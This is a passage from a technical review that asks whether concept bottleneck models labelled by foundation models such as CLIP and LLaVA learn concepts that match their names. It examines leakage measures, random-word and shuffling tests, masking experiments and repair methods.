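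Training on regions does not address leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Yan and colleagues' model passes soft scores to its label predictor and identifies 86.0% of the birds, whereas Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier reached 37.5% from the true image-level concepts. Noisy labels may account for some of that gap. But in a single run without any of the three region objectives, species accuracy was 86.2%, although the heat maps usually missed the right part. Correcting the heat maps therefore barely changed species accuracy, which suggests that the scores still carry much more than the concepts. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers and training the label predictor only on true concepts would show how much of the 86% depends on leakage.

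## Whether concepts labelled by foundation models match their names

Training on marked regions requires even more human labelling than an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Many recent designs use no human concept labels. Instead, a language model generates the concepts, and a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, scores each image for each concept.

### From a class name to a concept score

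Two systems from 2023 set the pattern: Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, and LaBo (short for "language in a bottle"), by Yang and colleagues. The process has four steps:

1. A language model receives the name of each class and lists features that would help someone recognise it.
2. Software removes phrases that are too long or that nearly repeat another phrase. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 proposed an average of 26.4 concepts per class for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and that 17.5 of them survived.
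3. CLIP converts the image $x$ into a vector $E_V(x)$ and each phrase $t_j$ into a vector $E_T(t_j)$. The concept's score is the cosine of the angle between them: $$s_j(x)=\cos\big(E_V(x),\,E_T(t_j)\big)$$
4. LaBo trains a linear label predictor directly on these similarities. Label-free CBM first trains a linear layer on top of another image network to reproduce the similarities, then fits a label predictor that uses only some of the layer's outputs.

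The argument from supervision relied on people labelling photographs for concepts such as a curved beak. Here the labels come from CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase, and no person checks the photographs. A concept's score therefore matches the human meaning of its name only as far as CLIP learned that meaning from captions. A low training error shows that the layer reproduces CLIP's similarities, including those that are wrong.

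The list of concepts can also be faulty. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) found entries such as "a loud, harsh cry" and "a trackpad or mouse" in published lists for the bird photographs. CLIP scores every photograph for the cry, although a photograph contains no sound. Tailoring the list to the classes may not improve accuracy either. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), accuracy was two to three points higher with a general list of concepts than with a generated one for all four networks compared.

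### Machine labels against expert labels

To test the quality of the labels separately from the quality of the concept list, Debole and colleagues gave every model the concepts that came with each dataset. They compared a standard model trained on expert labels with LaBo, Label-free CBM and two models that learn from yes-or-no labels. One of these, VLG-CBM, gets its labels from Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. The other, which they call "naïve", gets them from LLaVA, which answers questions about images.

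They used three datasets. Shapes3D has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the label is whether the scene contains a red pill. CelebA has celebrity faces with 39 concepts, and the label is the person's recorded gender. The third is the bird dataset with its 112 concepts. The first comparison was between the machine labels and the expert ones, with precision and recall averaged over the concepts:

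| Source of labels | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

CLIP's similarity scores have no natural cut-off between "yes" and "no", so the researchers fitted one using human labels, which overstates CLIP's performance. The models must have encountered simple colours and shapes before, so the researchers suspect that the models did badly on Shapes3D because its artificial scenes look unlike their training images.

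The bird results look too good. Crowdworkers looking at individual photographs agree with the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so a detector using only the image should struggle to match those labels this closely. Information about the species may have helped, since LLaVA's prompt, at least, included the image's class name.

### Measuring leakage from the least relevant concepts

Debole and colleagues then measured the concepts that the trained models had learned. Their leakage measure starts from the idea that concepts unrelated to the label shouldn't help predict it:

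1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's to get $\text{gap}_\ell$, and repeat for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$.

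Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0)}{\sum_{\ell}\big(1-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)\big)}$$

The denominator is the largest total gap possible. Suppose a model has three concepts. As they are added one at a time, their true values give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, while the model's concept scores give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The positive gaps add up to 0.6 out of a possible 0.9, so leakage is 0.67.

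Each cell below gives the F1 score for the label, the area under the curve (AUC) for the concepts, and the leakage.

| Model | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| Naïve (LLaVA) | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
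| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

Label-free CBM detects the red pill almost as reliably as the expert-labelled model, although its concept scores are far worse. On the face images, all four machine-labelled models predict the label at least as well as the expert-labelled one, but their concepts are again worse. Debole and colleagues conclude that label accuracy and concept quality are not strongly related. The main exception to the pattern of poor concepts is VLG-CBM on the bird images, where Grounding DINO's labels were close to the expert ones.

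The paper describes the concept figures as areas under the ROC curve, but they are more likely areas under a precision-recall curve. Guessing scores 0.5 on a ROC curve, so a value of 0.17 would mean that the scores usually rank images without a concept above images with it. On a precision-recall curve, guessing scores the share of images that have the concept, which would be about 0.12 here because each Shapes3D image has five of the 42 concepts. On either reading, the machine-labelled concepts match their names much less well than the expert-labelled ones.

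The leakage figures are harder to use. Debole and colleagues point out that a model that predicts labels badly will tend to show little leakage, because it rarely predicts them better than the true concepts do. The true bird concepts are also hard to beat, since their class-level values nearly identify the species. Label-free CBM therefore gets a leakage of 0.01 on the birds even though its scores carry little information about the concepts they name. A score can be unrelated to its concept, carry information about the species instead, and still count as leak-free if it predicts the species no better than the true value does.

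Across all 75 trained models, those with higher label accuracy tended to leak more (rank correlation 0.64). The correlation was 0.97 on the bird dataset but did not appear on either of the other two datasets alone. Part of the correlation comes from the leakage measure, which gives inaccurate models low leakage scores. Expert labels do not reliably prevent leakage. On the face dataset, the expert-labelled model and LaBo leaked about equally.

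### Replacing the concepts with random words

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts used to classify ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings of letters and, separately, with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Models built like Label-free CBM still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. If the models' decisions depended on what their concepts mean, these replacements should have ruined their accuracy.

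The reason is simple algebra. A linear layer $W_c$ turns the image features $h(x)$ into concept scores, and a linear label predictor $W_f$ turns the scores into a prediction:

$$W_f\big(W_c\,h(x)\big)=(W_fW_c)\,h(x)=W\,h(x)$$

The two layers amount to one linear classifier on the image features. Suppose there are two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the scores named "jurisprudence" and "record" are $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$. The label predictor can recover $h_1$ by adding the two scores and halving the result. With enough linearly independent scores, it can recover every feature, whatever the scores are named.

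Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor so that the layers no longer collapse into one. Replacing the relevant concepts with random words then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points from about 85%, which implies that the model still got roughly 60% right, when guessing would get 1%. The non-linear step therefore makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't force the model to use their meaning. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that many meaningless scores can together preserve most of the information in an image. Tapli and colleagues say their models still need testing for leakage.

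Another remedy is to limit the label predictor to a few concepts per class, so it is less able to reassemble the features. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes this after showing that information can leak even through an untrained concept layer.

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found that random words worked as well as GPT-written descriptions when CLIP classified images without further training. This result casts less doubt on bottleneck models, because CLIP also received the class names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a baseline, and it would be useful if other papers in the field did too.

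### Shuffling the scores among images

Park shuffled the concepts' training values among the images of CIFAR-100. Label-free CBM classified 65.3% of test images correctly when trained on the shuffled values, compared with 64.8% when trained on the real ones. A hard model and Park's latent class model both fell to 1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

To run the test, Park had to switch off a safeguard in Label-free CBM. The safeguard drops concepts the layer can't reproduce, and it would have dropped every concept in the test. It would therefore catch shuffled values, but it compares the layer only with CLIP, so it would keep a concept that CLIP consistently gets wrong.

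The hard and latent class models also learned from CLIP's labels, so the leak comes from Label-free CBM's continuous scores, not from machine labelling alone. Passing the test doesn't show that CLIP's labels are right.

Correcting concept values produced the same contrast. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, supplying the "true" values of 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered Label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%. Label-free CBM has no yes-or-no values to correct, so Park replaced each score with the average for training images that had the same concept label. The label predictor had evidently relied on the variation in scores among images with the same concept label, which this replacement removed. The "true" values came from CLIP, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to corrections from a person.

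### Deleting the part that a concept names

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues tested whether label-free scores depend on the right part of the image. They blacked out the box around the part a concept describes and measured how much of the concept's score remained. They included only concepts that GPT-4o had judged to be present.

| Model | Birds | Animals | Skin disease |
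|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 87% | 94% | 81% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| Locality-aware | 79% | 88% | 66% |

These percentages make the scores look more stable than they are. On the birds, the reported figures imply that a typical Label-free score fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. But the researchers had squashed the scores into the range 0 to 1, which shrinks changes in large scores. Before squashing, the same score fell from about 1.8 to 1.1, a loss of roughly two fifths. However, the researchers did not delete unrelated regions for comparison, as Raman and colleagues did in their masking tests, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the black box itself.

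In the same experiments, Jeon and colleagues checked the explanations by asking GPT-4o whether the concepts that had contributed most to each decision were present in the image. For Label-free CBM on the birds, only 45% were, compared with 68% for VLG-CBM and 77% for the locality-aware model. Human judges would have been better, because GPT-4o makes mistakes and had also written the concept list.

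VLG-CBM's explanations were more accurate than Label-free CBM's, but its heat maps landed on the right bird part less often (54% versus 65%). This is surprising because VLG-CBM uses a detector that draws a box around each concept. However, even when the detector finds the right part and supplies a correct label, the network trained on that label can still rely on something else.

### Adding a few expert labels

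Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared CLIP's scores with expert labels on three datasets, then tried to improve the scores by adding a small trainable correction to each. They trained the correction on a few images per class with expert concept labels, and used a second objective to make scores similar within a class and different between classes.

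| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, repaired | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Objects (RIVAL) | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

The 24.4% can't be ordinary accuracy, since always answering "no" would easily beat it. It is probably the share of the attributes present that the model detects. Selvaraj and colleagues also found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts. A mostly yellow bird with a black wing might therefore get a high score for "yellow wing", which would make that score a proxy in the sense used here.

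The gains are large for so few labels, but the second objective could produce some of them without improving concept detection. Making all birds of a species score alike encourages the model to reproduce the species' list of attributes rather than detect them in each image, which raises concept accuracy on class-level labels. The paper doesn't test which part of the image the repaired scores depend on. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes a more promising approach, choosing examples with and without each concept from across the classes so that the class is less informative about whether the concept is present.

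### Training against leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the label-leakage score (CTL) into a training loss. The loss for each concept is $(\Delta_i/H(Y))^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the label information in the concept's score minus that in its reference value $C_i$. They estimate $\Delta_i$ with a smooth formula so that they can use gradient descent. Because the difference is squared, the loss also penalises a score that carries less information about the label than its reference value does, whereas CTL ignores negative differences.

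They tested it on news articles with pictures, which the model had to sort into four topics. Adding the loss cut average label leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. Of the four methods compared, only the full method, which also uses a more flexible label predictor, kept improving in accuracy as they corrected more concepts.

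The weakness is in the reference values $C_i$. For the news articles, Claude proposed the concepts, and CLIP and a text model scored them. If CLIP's score for "athletic performance" already separates food articles from music articles, the loss counts that information as part of the concept. A model can then reach zero loss by leaking exactly as much as CLIP does. The corrections came from the same scores, so they show that the model agrees with CLIP and the text model.

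The bird experiment did use human attribute labels, but the researchers turned those labels into a text description of each bird and gave it to the model along with the photograph. The model could get the concepts from the text, so its results are weak evidence of whether it can recognize them in the photograph.

### The case for doing without human labels

Supporters of these models can reply that without generated labels there would often be no concept model at all. *Clarity* (2026) calls concept annotation "a very strenuous process" and adds that people may disagree about whether a concept is present. A hospital with a million scans won't find enough radiologists to mark a hundred findings on each. Generated lists are also longer. According to Debole and colleagues, the original versions of these models used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts for the bird images, against 112 in the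 standard list. Researchers can also replace the list without relabelling anything, as *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does with concepts from newer language models.

Lower cost is an advantage, and human labels also have serious faults, as the bird dataset shows. The argument from coverage is weaker. A longer list may describe the image more completely, or it may just give the label predictor more inputs, and the random-word results show that the second effect can be large. Researchers can't use accuracy to distinguish these effects unless they compare the list with an equally long list of random phrases.

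A stronger reply is that these studies used outdated annotators. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues chose a small version of LLaVA to save computing time. They expect that larger models might label better, and their results don't set an upper limit on how well current models can label concepts. But even perfect machine labels would only make concept bottleneck models as good as those trained on expert labels, which can still leak information or rely on proxies.

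To trust the names, a user would need evidence at each step. Several people should independently label a sample of images. The sample should include images of the same class with and without the concept, so that a machine can't infer the label from the class. The machine's labels should agree with the people's labels about as well as the people agree with one another. The trained model should lose nearly all its accuracy when its concepts are random phrases or its training values are shuffled. Changing a bird's beak in the image should change the beak score but not the wing score. Corrections from a person, rather than from CLIP, should improve the predictions. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) aims to improve machine-labelled concepts with as few expert annotations as possible. Researchers should keep some of those annotations out of training and use them to check the names.
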